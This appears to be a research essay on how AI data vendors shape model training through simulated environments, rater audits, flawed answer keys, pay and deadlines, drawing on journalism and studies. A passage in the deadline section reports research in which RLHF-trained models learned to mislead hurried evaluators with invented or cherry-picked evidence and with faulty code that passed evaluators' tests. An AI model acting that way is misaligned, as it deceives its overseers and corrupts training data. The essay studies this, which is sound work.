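A laboratory can examine such an environment more easily than it can examine a rater's taste, because it can read the success test and see which methods pass. OpenAI's guidelines recommend reviewing training datasets with AI agents and by hand, and adjusting graders to penalize models for exploiting their tests. But searching for repeated invoice numbers isn't an exploit. A reviewer would have to know what errors real ledgers contain to notice that the office makes the search too reliable, and the laboratory may have gone to the vendor because it lacked that knowledge.

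An environment may need only an engineer and a few accountants, where a rating project would have needed hundreds of people. A model can practice in it thousands of times, and the decision to copy eight rows affects every attempt. Vendors could therefore use far fewer raters without losing influence, because the people who write the environments would each decide more.

### Mercor buys Deeptune

Mercor announced on 9 July 2026 that it would buy Deeptune, which builds software for environments. Earlier that year, Fortune (2026) had described Deeptune's products as simulations of the daily work of accountants, customer-support staff and DevOps engineers, who keep software systems running. Foody writes that Deeptune has recreated hundreds of business applications, from spreadsheets to Salesforce, a customer-management program. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer, and Mercor's experts were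 writing tasks and verifiers.

Mercor and Deeptune did not disclose the purchase price, according to Lazarus's *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026). Foody had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round a few months before the purchase. He told Lazarus that a possible acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation". Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026) announced in February that Mercor had also bought Sepal AI, which makes training data, tests and environments.

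Having bought Deeptune, Mercor can supply the expert, the task, the tools and the success test. In the accounts office example, it could decide both whether the model has email and what counts as finding a duplicate. But laboratories may still specify each part, as OpenAI did for PRM800K.

Foody also makes the main claim of the automation view in his announcement, writing that a model can now learn almost any task that somebody can clearly define and score, and that the shortage is of environments. He sells environments, so he has a commercial reason to believe this. But if he is right, whoever defines the task and how it is scored strongly influences what the model learns, even when a program does the scoring.

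This influence is less certain to stay with companies that employ raters. Contrary Research names Prime Intellect and Mechanize as specialists in building environments that have never run a labeling business. Prime Intellect reported more than $100 million in annualized revenue. Contrary notes that environments are a software product, so Surge's strong position in labeling won't automatically carry over. An experienced programmer might build a better, or at least cheaper, simulated accounts office than a company that is good at recruiting accountants.

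Vendors are also automating their own work. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* relays Mercor's claim that it spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on salaries. The claim is hard to interpret, since "salaries" may leave out the contractors, who receive most of Mercor's revenue. If it is accurate, models probably do a good deal of the work at Mercor, and a criterion that a laboratory buys as expert judgment may come partly from a model.

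### Spending and the share of reward

Reliable figures for what laboratories spent on human data and environments in 2026 are scarce. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year, about as much as Surge's revenue in 2024. This is a secondhand account of a discussion, and it doesn't separate what Anthropic would buy from what it would build itself. For earlier years, Contrary reports that Meta spent $150 million on Surge in 2024 and that Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year.

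Broader estimates vary too much to be useful. Contrary cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for the whole data-labeling market in 2026, then calculates a possible market of $35 billion to $70 billion by assuming that companies spend 10 to 20% as much on data as on computing. That percentage comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data.

Even accurate spending totals would not settle the dispute, because spending may not reflect influence. A laboratory might pay a vendor $50 million for software that only runs tests the laboratory wrote, while a cheap rubric might determine which method a model uses for every valuation.

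A better measure would be the share of reward in frontier training that depends on criteria vendors wrote. If it were 2%, the automation view would be largely right about reinforcement learning, though vendors could still influence a model through demonstrations. If it were 60%, most of the reward would still depend on vendors, even if programs did all the scoring. Laboratories would also have to say which criteria they had specified or rewritten, because a success test that a vendor wrote to a laboratory's specification would support the view that laboratories decide what gets rewarded.

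Any measure of the share of reward that vendors' criteria decide would need to specify whether it counts all training attempts or only the useful ones. Under GRPO, a problem provides no information about accuracy when every attempt at it earns the same score. Suppose 70% of a model's training attempts are at mathematics problems with known answers, and 30% take place in vendors' environments. If the model already solves nine in ten of the mathematics problems every time, only attempts at the remaining tenth can be useful, which is 7% of all attempts. If results vary on 60% of the vendors' tasks, those tasks supply another 18%. Vendors' criteria would then decide the reward for 30% of all attempts but 72% of the useful ones (18 of every 25).

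A laboratory could probably calculate this from its own training records, which should show which test or grader produced each reward, but none is known to have published the result. Stanford CRFM, a university center that scores developers on their openness, covers o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. OpenAI said "human trainers" were among its sources of data. It did not disclose its main sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gave them, or which models generated synthetic data and for what purpose. Even with full answers, outsiders would know which vendors worked from OpenAI's instructions, but not how much of the reward depended on criteria the vendors had added.

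## Do vendors' audits reward sound reasoning or conformity?

Vendors use audits to decide which raters to keep and whose judgments to count, and these audits can add criteria that aren't in the written guidelines. If reviewers keep sending back a rater's last-digit solutions, she will probably stop submitting them, even if the guidelines allow them. Vendors need audits because laboratories don't want to pay for random clicks. But nearly every audit compares a rater's judgment with another person's, so how well it tests her reasoning is limited by how well that person reasoned.

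### From interview to removal

A vendor can check raters at seven points, and each check rests on an assumption.

| Check | What it can detect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry interview or exam | Missing knowledge, poor communication | The examiner's idea of a good answer suits the work |
| Project training | Misread guidelines | The trainer's sample judgments are right |
| Gold tasks | Carelessness, misunderstanding | The preset judgment is correct, and no other is |
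| Agreement between raters | Judgments that depend on who made them | Raters don't share a mistake |
| Human review | Errors a second person can recognize | The reviewer knows at least as much as the rater |
| Automated checks | Copied or machine-written text, suspicious speed | Honest work looks different from dishonest work |
| Removal | Repeated failure on the other checks | The scores behind the decision were fair |

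Even the interview can favor one style of thinking. The news site bianet reported in 2026 that an AI avatar interviews applicants to platforms such as Mercor and Outlier and counts their filler words and words per minute. It is also supposed to measure how logical their thinking is from cadence, enunciation and pacing. If that is right, a mathematician who is silent for ten seconds before noticing the pattern in the last digits could lose to one who talks fluently through subtraction. Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2% of applicants, so even a slight preference for fluent speakers would change who does the rating.

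### What gold tasks measure

Gold tasks are good at detecting lack of effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can't see how hard a rater is trying. In one version of the model, a rater judges attentively some of the time and otherwise picks at random. If 95% of attentive raters prefer the first of two answers, a rater who is attentive 80% of the time picks it with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, while one who always picks at random chooses it half the time. If attentive raters are evenly split, both raters pick the first answer half the time, and the company learns nothing about their effort.

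A gold task should therefore have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work, so that raters can't spot it. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to choose the pairs it was most certain about as gold tasks, and suggest having human experts filter them. In an experiment with 90 raters from Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, they compared these disguised tasks with plain instructions such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they measured the gap in accuracy on the rest of the work between raters who passed every gold task and raters who failed at least one. The passing raters' lead was larger with the disguised tasks.

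This method should exclude most choices between two valid methods, because attentive raters disagree about them, but it could still include one. Suppose earlier raters all followed the project manager's ruling that the clearer solution is the one that generalizes. A reward model trained on their choices would rank subtraction above last digits with very high confidence, so the pair could become a gold task, and a rater who disagreed would look careless. The experts who filter the candidates might catch this, unless they had learned the same rule. Liu and colleagues tested only preferences and leave reasoning tasks to future work.

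### A key that rejects valid steps

Gold tasks for reasoning usually need a key that marks each step as valid or invalid, and whoever writes it can mistake an unusual step for an invalid one. Suppose a vendor tests raters on 100 steps, of which 70 are valid and familiar, 10 are valid but unusual, and 20 are invalid. The key marks the 70 familiar steps and the 20 invalid steps correctly, but it marks the 10 unusual steps as invalid.

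A rater who judges all 100 steps correctly agrees with the key on only 90, because the key is wrong about the other 10. If the vendor requires 95% agreement, she fails. Another rater, who has learned from past feedback to reject anything unusual, agrees with the key on all 100 steps and passes. He could even approve 5 of the 20 invalid steps and still pass with 95%, despite having misjudged 15 steps in total.

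Repeated testing makes her removal more likely. If the vendor gives her 20 gold tasks at a time and 10% of the answer key is wrong, she passes a test when it includes at most one faulty item, which happens about 39% of the time. Her chance of passing five tests in a row is below 1%.

Vendors sell expert judgment as evidence, but this audit removes the rater who supplies the best evidence. Under Coyne's extension model, removing her is not a mistake, because she did not judge as the designers would.

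The 10% figure is invented, and no vendor is known to have published the error rate of its answer keys. Thresholds of 95% do exist. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), a study of whether texts conflict with people's values, required native speakers to mark more than 95% of certain test samples as inappropriate. The researchers chose samples very likely to deserve that label, so a rater who marked everything inappropriate would also have passed. OpenAI's 75% threshold for PRM800K would have kept the accurate rater in the example, but also one who got a fifth of the steps wrong.

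### Agreement and shared mistakes

When there is no key, a vendor can measure how often raters agree with one another. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

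Kappa doesn't correct for a mistake that both raters make. If two raters reject all 10 unusual steps in the example and judge the rest correctly, they agree on every step and their kappa is 1, even though both are wrong about 10 steps. The accurate rater approves 80 steps and each of them approves 70, so she would agree with either one by chance on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of steps. They actually agree on 90%, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.74. A vendor could therefore raise its reported agreement by removing the accurate rater.

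Some researchers therefore check accuracy separately. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), models from three companies graded the same 50 solutions and agreed closely, with kappas between 0.96 and 1. The models could have made the same mistakes, so people also audited a random 10% of the full grading run. They found precision and recall above 97%, so the grader approved few wrong solutions and rejected few correct ones.

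Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean low quality, because competent mathematicians can judge the same argument differently. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, so a vendor that settles disputes in favor of the more confident reviewer may reject more arguments.

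Much of this disagreement seems to concern unusual arguments. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but largely agreed about typical proofs. Many steps in a reasoning trace are simpler than a whole proof, so raters should agree about those steps more often.

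In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two people who marked the same undergraduate homework gave exactly the same mark only 32.3% of the time. Exact matches are rarer on finer scales, so this doesn't mean they disagreed about which solutions were right.

### What happens to the minority

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to evaluate long texts, found that about 30% of papers report how they settle disagreements between raters, most often by majority vote. Some projects drop disputed items instead. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which collected preferences from PhD students, removed 15% of its samples because the students could not agree. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when a model should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only items on which all three raters agreed.

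Dropping disputed items is fairer to unusual reasoning than a majority vote only if enough raters recognize the reasoning. Suppose each of three raters, judging independently, has a 40% chance of recognizing that an unusual step is valid. A majority vote would reject about 65% of such steps. A rule that keeps only unanimous verdicts would discard 72% of them and label 77% of the rest invalid, because three rejections are more likely than three approvals. The training data would contain fewer unusual steps, and a larger share of them would be mislabeled.

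*Minority Reports* (Liao et al., 2025) also examines how much a project could save if it knew in advance which raters would contradict the aggregated answer. It treats contradicting responses as unnecessary redundancy, which makes sense when the majority is right. But if only one rater in three recognizes a valid step, such a project would avoid paying for her response.

Filtering can remove a large part of a mathematics dataset. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training to find the earliest error in solutions written by models. Three experts judged each solution, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed or, rarely, because the experts found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three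 experts had agreed on 66.7% for grade-school problems but only 47.8% for the hardest problems, from Omni-MATH.

Some discarded solutions were probably just confusing. Others may have contained steps that only some experts could follow, and a laboratory would most need to understand these cases.

### An unfamiliar step on Outlier

The Outlier account, which is secondhand and describes one person's experience, shows where a reviewer might meet such a step. Each time circe's friend corrected the first faulty line of a reasoning trace, the model tried again, keeping every line up to and including his correction. Other mathematicians had to approve each question and its answer, but circe doesn't mention anyone approving the corrected steps.

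If reviewers looked only at questions and answers, they would not have challenged an unfamiliar step, or a wrong step that led to the right answer. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, experts checked model solutions with correct final answers and found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to Omni-MATH problems. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, and on Outlier a person had already read each trace line by line.

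If reviewers did read the steps, they could reject a valid one because they didn't recognize it. Suppose the model wrongly calculates that 100 − 50 − 20 leaves 30 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The rater could correct this by adding back the 10 multiples of 10, or by switching to last digits. A reviewer who expected subtraction might wonder why the trace changes method, but she could check the new line in a minute. If a step rested on a little-known theorem, she might need an afternoon to check it but only a few seconds to reject it. How Outlier's reviewers decide such cases is not public.

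Instructions on other projects can push reviewers towards rejection. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models reason about logic puzzles, raters who were uncertain were told to mark an error if a step seemed questionable or insufficiently justified. The three raters agreed about 91% of the time, which the paper describes as high consistency. Sharing a rule for doubtful cases would raise agreement whether or not the doubtful steps were wrong. HumanSignal, which makes labeling software and also runs labeling projects, asks reviewers in its guide *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio* to approve work that is "accurate, consistent, and aligned with the project’s guidelines". A last-digit step could be accurate but inconsistent with what everyone else submits.

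Giving reviewers a worked solution can make their job easier, but it can also make them less open to other methods. The experts working for Zheng and colleagues only had to find errors, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves. The researchers gave them reference solutions but still told them to verify each step. OpenAI had not given reference solutions to its labelers for PRM800K. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the reference solutions made experts harsher on other methods.

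Models that grade proofs can have this bias. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of students' solutions 86.7% of the time, while the graduate assistants agreed with a model 67.3% of the time. The model sometimes gave a lower grade when a student's approach differed significantly from the instructor's solution. It also expected students to spell out more of their reasoning.

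*GTBench* (2026), a test of models on graph theory, found kappas of 0.48 to 0.64 for agreement between two human experts and a model judge. On one topic, the experts attributed the errors to made-up claims, while the judge attributed them to the wrong algorithm. A vendor that used such a judge to explain rejections might teach raters to avoid a sound method.

### The case for audits, and for appeals

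Without audits, more work from raters who click at random or use a language model would reach the laboratory. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained about people who tried to cheat the system and then protested when they lost access.

Even the faulty key in the example is useful against such people. Someone who clicks at random would agree with it on about 50 of the 100 steps, while the accurate rater agrees on 90. A threshold of 80% would remove the random clicker and keep the accurate rater. Most of the harm comes from setting the threshold too high for the quality of the key.

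Vendors can also correct a key, and raters' disagreements with it can help them find the errors. A careless rater's disagreements are scattered across the test, but accurate raters will all disagree with the key on the same 10 steps, where the key is wrong. If 40 of 50 otherwise reliable raters accept a step that the key rejects, the vendor should recheck that step. It has to do so before it removes some of these raters and coaches the others, because the disagreement then disappears and the key looks right.

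An appeal could expose the same error from a single case. Outlier has an appeals process. According to *Reddit Escalations*, an undated form created inside Scale, a rater who thinks a deactivation was unfair should email support, wait four days, and then submit the ticket number and a Reddit username. circe wrote that the friend could not appeal his sudden ban, so the process may have begun later, or he may never have found it. The form covers the rater's account and doesn't mention disputed judgments.

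HumanSignal's policy is broader, with formal appeals against quality decisions and task rejections as well as account actions (*Removal, disputes & appeals*). *How we're different from other platforms* adds that the company aims to coach raters before removing them, and that anyone it removes can ask why and request a review. That page still contains a note reminding staff to confirm what the company can promise about notice and appeals.

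Who hears an appeal also matters. *Disputes*, a help page for a data-coding platform with no known link to AI laboratories, describes a process in which a worker can explain why a reviewer's correction is wrong, but the same reviewer then decides. A reviewer who rejected a last-digit step because it was unfamiliar would at least have to read the explanation, but she could still reject the step again.

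These policies show that some raters can appeal, but no vendor is known to have published how often an appeal changes a gold key. Raters may also be reluctant to appeal. A communications expert who trained models for a leading laboratory through a talent broker told bianet that team leaders rarely answered requests for clarification, and that her colleagues worried openly that one poorly rated task could end their work. For a rater in that position, using subtraction next time is safer than arguing for last digits.

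### Telling an unfamiliar step from an invalid one

Requiring a written reason for each rejection would help most directly, because an invalid step usually has a specific fault and a merely unfamiliar one may not. A reviewer who rejects the claim that there are 10 multiples of 5 up to 100 can list 11 of them. To justify rejecting the last-digit method, she would have to find a number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 that is divisible by 2 or 5, and none exists. *MathDebugger* (2025), which collected errors in machine-made mathematics problems, required written justifications and had two reviewers check every label. It excluded raters whose accuracy fell below 90%, but measured accuracy only after this review, so a rater with an unusual reading had a chance to persuade a reviewer first.

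Reviewers should also be able to say that they don't know. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded proofs written by models, had to justify each verdict in writing. They could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted, and they could mark borderline verdicts as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of proofs. If they had been forced to choose, they would have rejected some of the proofs they were unsure about. Google removed much of this protection when it barred GlobalLogic raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise.

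A second review is most informative when the reviewer judges the step before seeing anyone else's verdict. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three raters each looked for the first faulty step in a solution. When they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons. This allows a good argument to persuade the majority, but a rater may also give in to the majority without being persuaded. A vendor could get the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by recording the verdicts before the discussion starts and keeping a record of each stage. Blind review still fails if the reviewers learned the same mistake from the same training slides, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the project.

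These methods take time and money. MathDebugger took 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers two months and cost about $50,000. Commercial vendors can do this kind of slow work if a customer pays for it. Turing supplied the raters for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of whether models can check difficult mathematics step by step, and the labeling took more than 500 hours.

Changing the gold key is probably cheaper. The key should record whether a step is valid, not whether it matches a reference solution, and it should include valid steps from several methods as well as faulty steps that look familiar. The vendor should score each group separately. With a corrected key, the rater in the example who rejects everything unusual would still score 90% overall, enough to pass many tests, but 0 out of 10 on the unusual steps. To find unusual steps, a vendor could start with the items it now discards because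 its raters disagree, and pay a few specialists to work out who was right.

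## Do pay and deadlines change which reasoning raters approve?

Vendors often pay raters in ways that discourage them from taking the time to work out which rater was right. Even if a project's guidelines favor neither the last-digit method nor subtraction, a rater with five minutes left may approve whichever she can check faster. The vendor would then have influenced the model's reasoning without writing a rule about it.

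Reporters have described raters' working conditions, mostly from raters' own accounts, and researchers have tested rushed or non-expert judges, though not at the vendors. No published study is known to have changed a vendor's deadline and recorded which reasoning its raters then approved.

### Shrinking targets at Mercor

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. Nearly all reported that demands grew, time per task shrank and pay fell as projects went on. One retail expert had to request inventory dashboards that a model would fail to build. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Another rater, Katya, enjoyed writing rubrics on her first Mercor project. On a later one, she also had to find prompts that made the model fail, in the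 same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

Mercor tracked its raters' time with a program called Insightful. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and raters who didn't type for a few minutes got a prompt asking whether they had been working. Chris, one of the raters, saw colleagues admit on Slack that a tricky task had taken them past the time target, and the next day they were gone. He began switching Insightful off while he read instructions, and when he ran over the target, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay.

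If a rater records only the target time when a task runs over, her hourly wage in effect becomes a fixed payment per task. Suppose a task takes eight hours and the rate is $40 an hour. With an eight-hour target, she earns $320. With a target of three and a half hours, she earns $140 for the same work, or $17.50 an hour. To earn $40 an hour, she would have to finish in less than half the time.

Monitoring of this kind may also discourage raters from stopping to think. A rater who works through a proof on paper isn't typing, so the software can't easily distinguish her from someone who has left the room. If she expects to lose pay for time spent looking up an unfamiliar theorem, she has a reason to prefer steps she already knows. This is a guess, because none of the raters Dzieza quotes describes checking reasoning under the software.

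Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this is project-based contract work that can extend, pause or end at any time. She attributed many of the complaints to people expecting something like a full-time job. Her reply addresses the complaint about instability, but not whether three and a half hours was enough to do the task well. Mercor gave a similar reply to the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, who was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. According to an excerpt from her essay in Longreads (2026), the company said it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

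People with grievances are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so these accounts may make the work look worse than it usually is. Dzieza also met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month, and raters who joined Mercor early reported good pay and human supervisors who could answer questions.

His explanation for the shrinking targets is convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions. A laboratory buys a batch of data, pauses the project to see how the data affects its model, and then asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task take longer, so the vendor's quoted price is now too low, and the vendor cuts pay or hurries its raters. If a laboratory asks for a more thorough check of every step without paying more, the raters could end up rushing those checks.

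Sometimes the client seems to be the one who shortens the time allowed for tasks. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project for a leading laboratory on which, according to one rater, the client drastically cut the time for each task. Raters got no pay for tasks that ran over, and the workforce tripled, so they also had to compete for tasks. If her account is right, the laboratory set the deadline and the vendor passed it on. Raters rarely know who made such a decision, since many don't know who the client is.

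### Google's raters and Outlier

Raters faced short deadlines before the expert marketplaces existed. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a Bloomberg investigation of the people who rated Bard, Gemini's predecessor. They sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge a response, which could involve comparing it with several sentences of evidence. In Fortune (2024), a Google Search rater in Oklahoma wrote that a timer gave her a few minutes per search result, less than the job required. She could also wait hours, unpaid, for a task.

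GlobalLogic's raters, who evaluate Gemini, faced pressure from workload as well as pay in 2025. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that managers announced heavier workloads for one team after layoffs. Content moderators had to maintain 97% accuracy but could not ask one another too many questions. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who usually had advanced degrees, started at $20 or more.

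GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said the raters work for Hitachi, GlobalLogic's owner, which is responsible for their employment conditions. But Google had stopped these raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise. If employment conditions include time limits on tasks, then the raters' employer decides how long they have to judge prompts that Google won't let them skip.

On Outlier, a rater could lose time even without a deadline. According to circe's secondhand account, Outlier did not pay one mathematician for his training or for problems it considered too easy. Once a rater in his position finds a type of problem that the platform accepts, he has a financial reason to keep writing that type, because his failed attempts are unpaid.

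Much of this work concerned search results, tone or the writing of tasks, so it may not reflect the conditions under which people judge reasoning. Mercor also recruits for jobs judging reasoning. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026) quotes an email inviting him to join a network of generalists who, among other things, "grade model output on general reasoning". This suggests that people without specialist training judge reasoning for Mercor. It is unknown whether they face targets like the retail expert's.

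### Twenty-five dollars a task

The way raters are paid can discourage careful checking. Suppose a vendor pays $25 for each task that a reviewer accepts and nothing for one the reviewer rejects. A rater can check every step in 50 minutes or skim the solution in 20.

| | Careful work | Quick work |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chance of acceptance | 95% | 85% |
| Tasks per hour | 1.2 | 3 |
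| Rejections per hour | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Pay per hour | $28.50 | $63.75 |

The quick rater earns more than twice as much as the careful one, despite having three times the rejection rate. If each rejection also costs the rater C dollars in future work, careful work is worth 28.50 − 0.06C dollars an hour and quick work is worth 63.75 − 0.45C. Careful work is worth more only when C is above 35.25 / 0.39, or about $90.

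A rejection could cost that much if it made removal more likely. Suppose each rejection adds one percentage point to the chance that the vendor removes a rater, and she expects to earn another $10,000 on the project. The expected loss is $100, so she should be careful. If she expects the project to end in two weeks and to earn only $2,000 more by then, the expected loss is $20 and she should hurry. A vendor that often cancels projects therefore weakens the threat of removal, because a rater who has lost seven projects in three months has little reason to protect her place on the eighth.

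Many raters may fear removal more than these sums suggest. In *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, Vermes cites a study in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year. Someone in that position could miss rent after losing even two weeks' pay.

But a rater who fears rejection can also avoid it by submitting whatever the reviewer expects, without working more carefully. Suppose the quick rater notices that reviewers hardly ever question subtraction, so she always prefers it. If this raises her chance of acceptance to 95%, she earns $71.25 an hour without spending more time on any task. Only a very large penalty would then make the careful method more attractive, because quick work still earns far more and the two methods are rejected equally often per task. The break-even cost of a rejection rises to about $475. A moderate increase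 in the penalty would mostly give raters a stronger reason to learn their reviewers' habits.

The reviewers may be in a hurry too. If they miss more of the quick rater's mistakes and accept 90% of her work, she earns $67.50 an hour, and a rejection would have to cost her about $163 before careful work paid better. Gold tasks with nearly certain answers don't solve this problem, because the better response is often obvious even to a rater who skims.

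The calculation also assumes there is always another task. If the vendor gave each rater a fixed number of tasks, the careful rater would earn slightly more per task, $23.75 against $21.25, but she would work an extra half hour for the $2.50. But tasks often go to whoever takes them first. Katya described raters jumping on new tasks "like piranhas" while a bar showed how few were left. In such a queue, a slow rater does fewer tasks even when the total is limited.

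*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomized experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not on others. The researchers concluded that a bonus helps only where more effort can produce a better result. Finding a false step in a long solution is probably such a task. Choosing between two valid methods isn't, because more checking won't show that either is wrong. For that choice, a bonus for agreeing with the reviewer would only reward guessing what the reviewer likes.

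### Judges with three to ten minutes

People in a hurry approve wrong answers, and training a model on human feedback can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models that are now old. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer about a long passage was correct, and ten minutes to judge a computer program. The researchers already knew which answers were correct, so they could count how many wrong answers people approved from each model before and after it was trained on human feedback.

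Training made the models better at winning approval but not at doing the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. In a project with 500 wrong answers about passages, a 24.1-point increase would put about 120 more of them into the data marked as correct.

Training had made the models harder to check. When they gave a wrong answer about a passage, they supported it with invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued for it consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read, but contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for and could pass the tests that the evaluators wrote. A rater who skims relies on these signs. In the counting problem, she might check whether the solution corrects for the multiples of 10, see that it does, and approve it despite a less familiar mistake.

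Wen and colleagues compared models but did not vary the time limit, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the problem the limit caused. It shows that people with a few minutes per answer can be misled more often after a model is trained. With an hour per answer, the evaluators might have caught most of the extra errors, or they might still have missed them because they lacked the knowledge.

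It does give a reason to expect that a fixed deadline will become less adequate over time. As a model learns to satisfy its raters, its remaining errors become harder to find, so raters need longer to judge each answer. Workers also take longer to write tasks that the model fails as it improves. A linguist told Dzieza that he went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at most, because the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he asked about. Yet the retail expert's target fell from eight hours to three and a half.

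For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in how assertive they were. They then compared the errors that crowdworkers marked in these answers with their own, more careful annotations. The crowdworkers trusted the assertive answers too much and missed more of the factual errors in them. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

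Confident wording could also mislead raters who label reasoning steps. "Clearly, 10 of these numbers are multiples of 5" might get past a rater more easily than "I think 10 of these numbers are multiples of 5", though both are false. The rater could find the mistake in a few seconds by counting, but the confident wording gives her less reason to count. Hosking and colleagues studied general factual errors, so their result supports this only by analogy.

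### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who can't meet a deadline can ask a chatbot for help, though vendors forbid it. The retail expert did this after her target fell. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the prompt sounded machine-written and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

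The laboratory was paying for a retail expert's knowledge of what models get wrong. Besides breaking the rule, her method may instead have given the laboratory a chatbot's description of its own weaknesses, rewritten by a second chatbot.

The best-known measurements of chatbot use by crowd workers come from 2023 and involve summarizing texts. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46% of a small sample of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, put the share at around 30% among workers given no instructions about using one. Combining a request not to use a model with obstacles such as disabled copying and pasting cut the share by about half.

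These rates may be too high or too low for vendors' raters today. Mercor's raters might use AI less, because the company interviews and monitors them and they can lose much better-paid work if they are caught. But chatbots are now far more capable and familiar, and some vendor tasks take eight hours, longer than any summary took, so raters could also use AI more. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a story from The Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some people doing so but gave no rate, and no vendor is known to have published one.

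Monitoring software also misses what raters do while it is switched off, and tight deadlines give them more reason to switch it off. Chris did so to read instructions carefully without exceeding his target, and the retail expert did so to consult chatbots, but their recorded hours might look the same. Misconduct is especially hard to detect in rating tasks, because a rater who pastes two solutions into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends can wait ten minutes before clicking.

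Suppose raters on the counting problem are evenly split between last digits and subtraction. If 30% of them secretly use a chatbot that picks subtraction 90% of the time, subtraction wins 62% of the comparisons (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90). If three raters judge each pair and the vendor delivers only the majority's choice, subtraction wins about 68%. The laboratory would see what looks like a clear human preference for subtraction, although the raters who judged for themselves were evenly split.

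If the chatbot is an earlier version of the model in training, the laboratory would be paying people to confirm the model's existing habits. With Constitutional AI, Anthropic at least knew the labels came from a model and could change the principles behind them. A laboratory that unknowingly buys a chatbot's judgments can't do this, and it may treat those judgments as evidence that people like its model's reasoning.

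Vendors usually justify the ban by saying that models get worse when trained on machine-written data, which researchers call model collapse. That danger mainly applies to text that a model learns to imitate. With ratings, a chatbot might even improve the data in one respect, since a current model may well catch a false algebra step that a tired person would miss. But its preferences would still influence every choice between valid methods. A laboratory that wanted this help would do better to pay for it openly and record which judgments came from the rater and which from the model.

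### Short, familiar or confident reasoning

The evidence that deadlines favor particular kinds of reasoning is much weaker than the evidence that hurried or inexpert judges miss errors. The case for a deadline effect is strongest for confident reasoning, because Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive answers. A deadline should strengthen this tendency by leaving raters less time to check whether an answer is correct, but the experiment did not compare raters under different deadlines.

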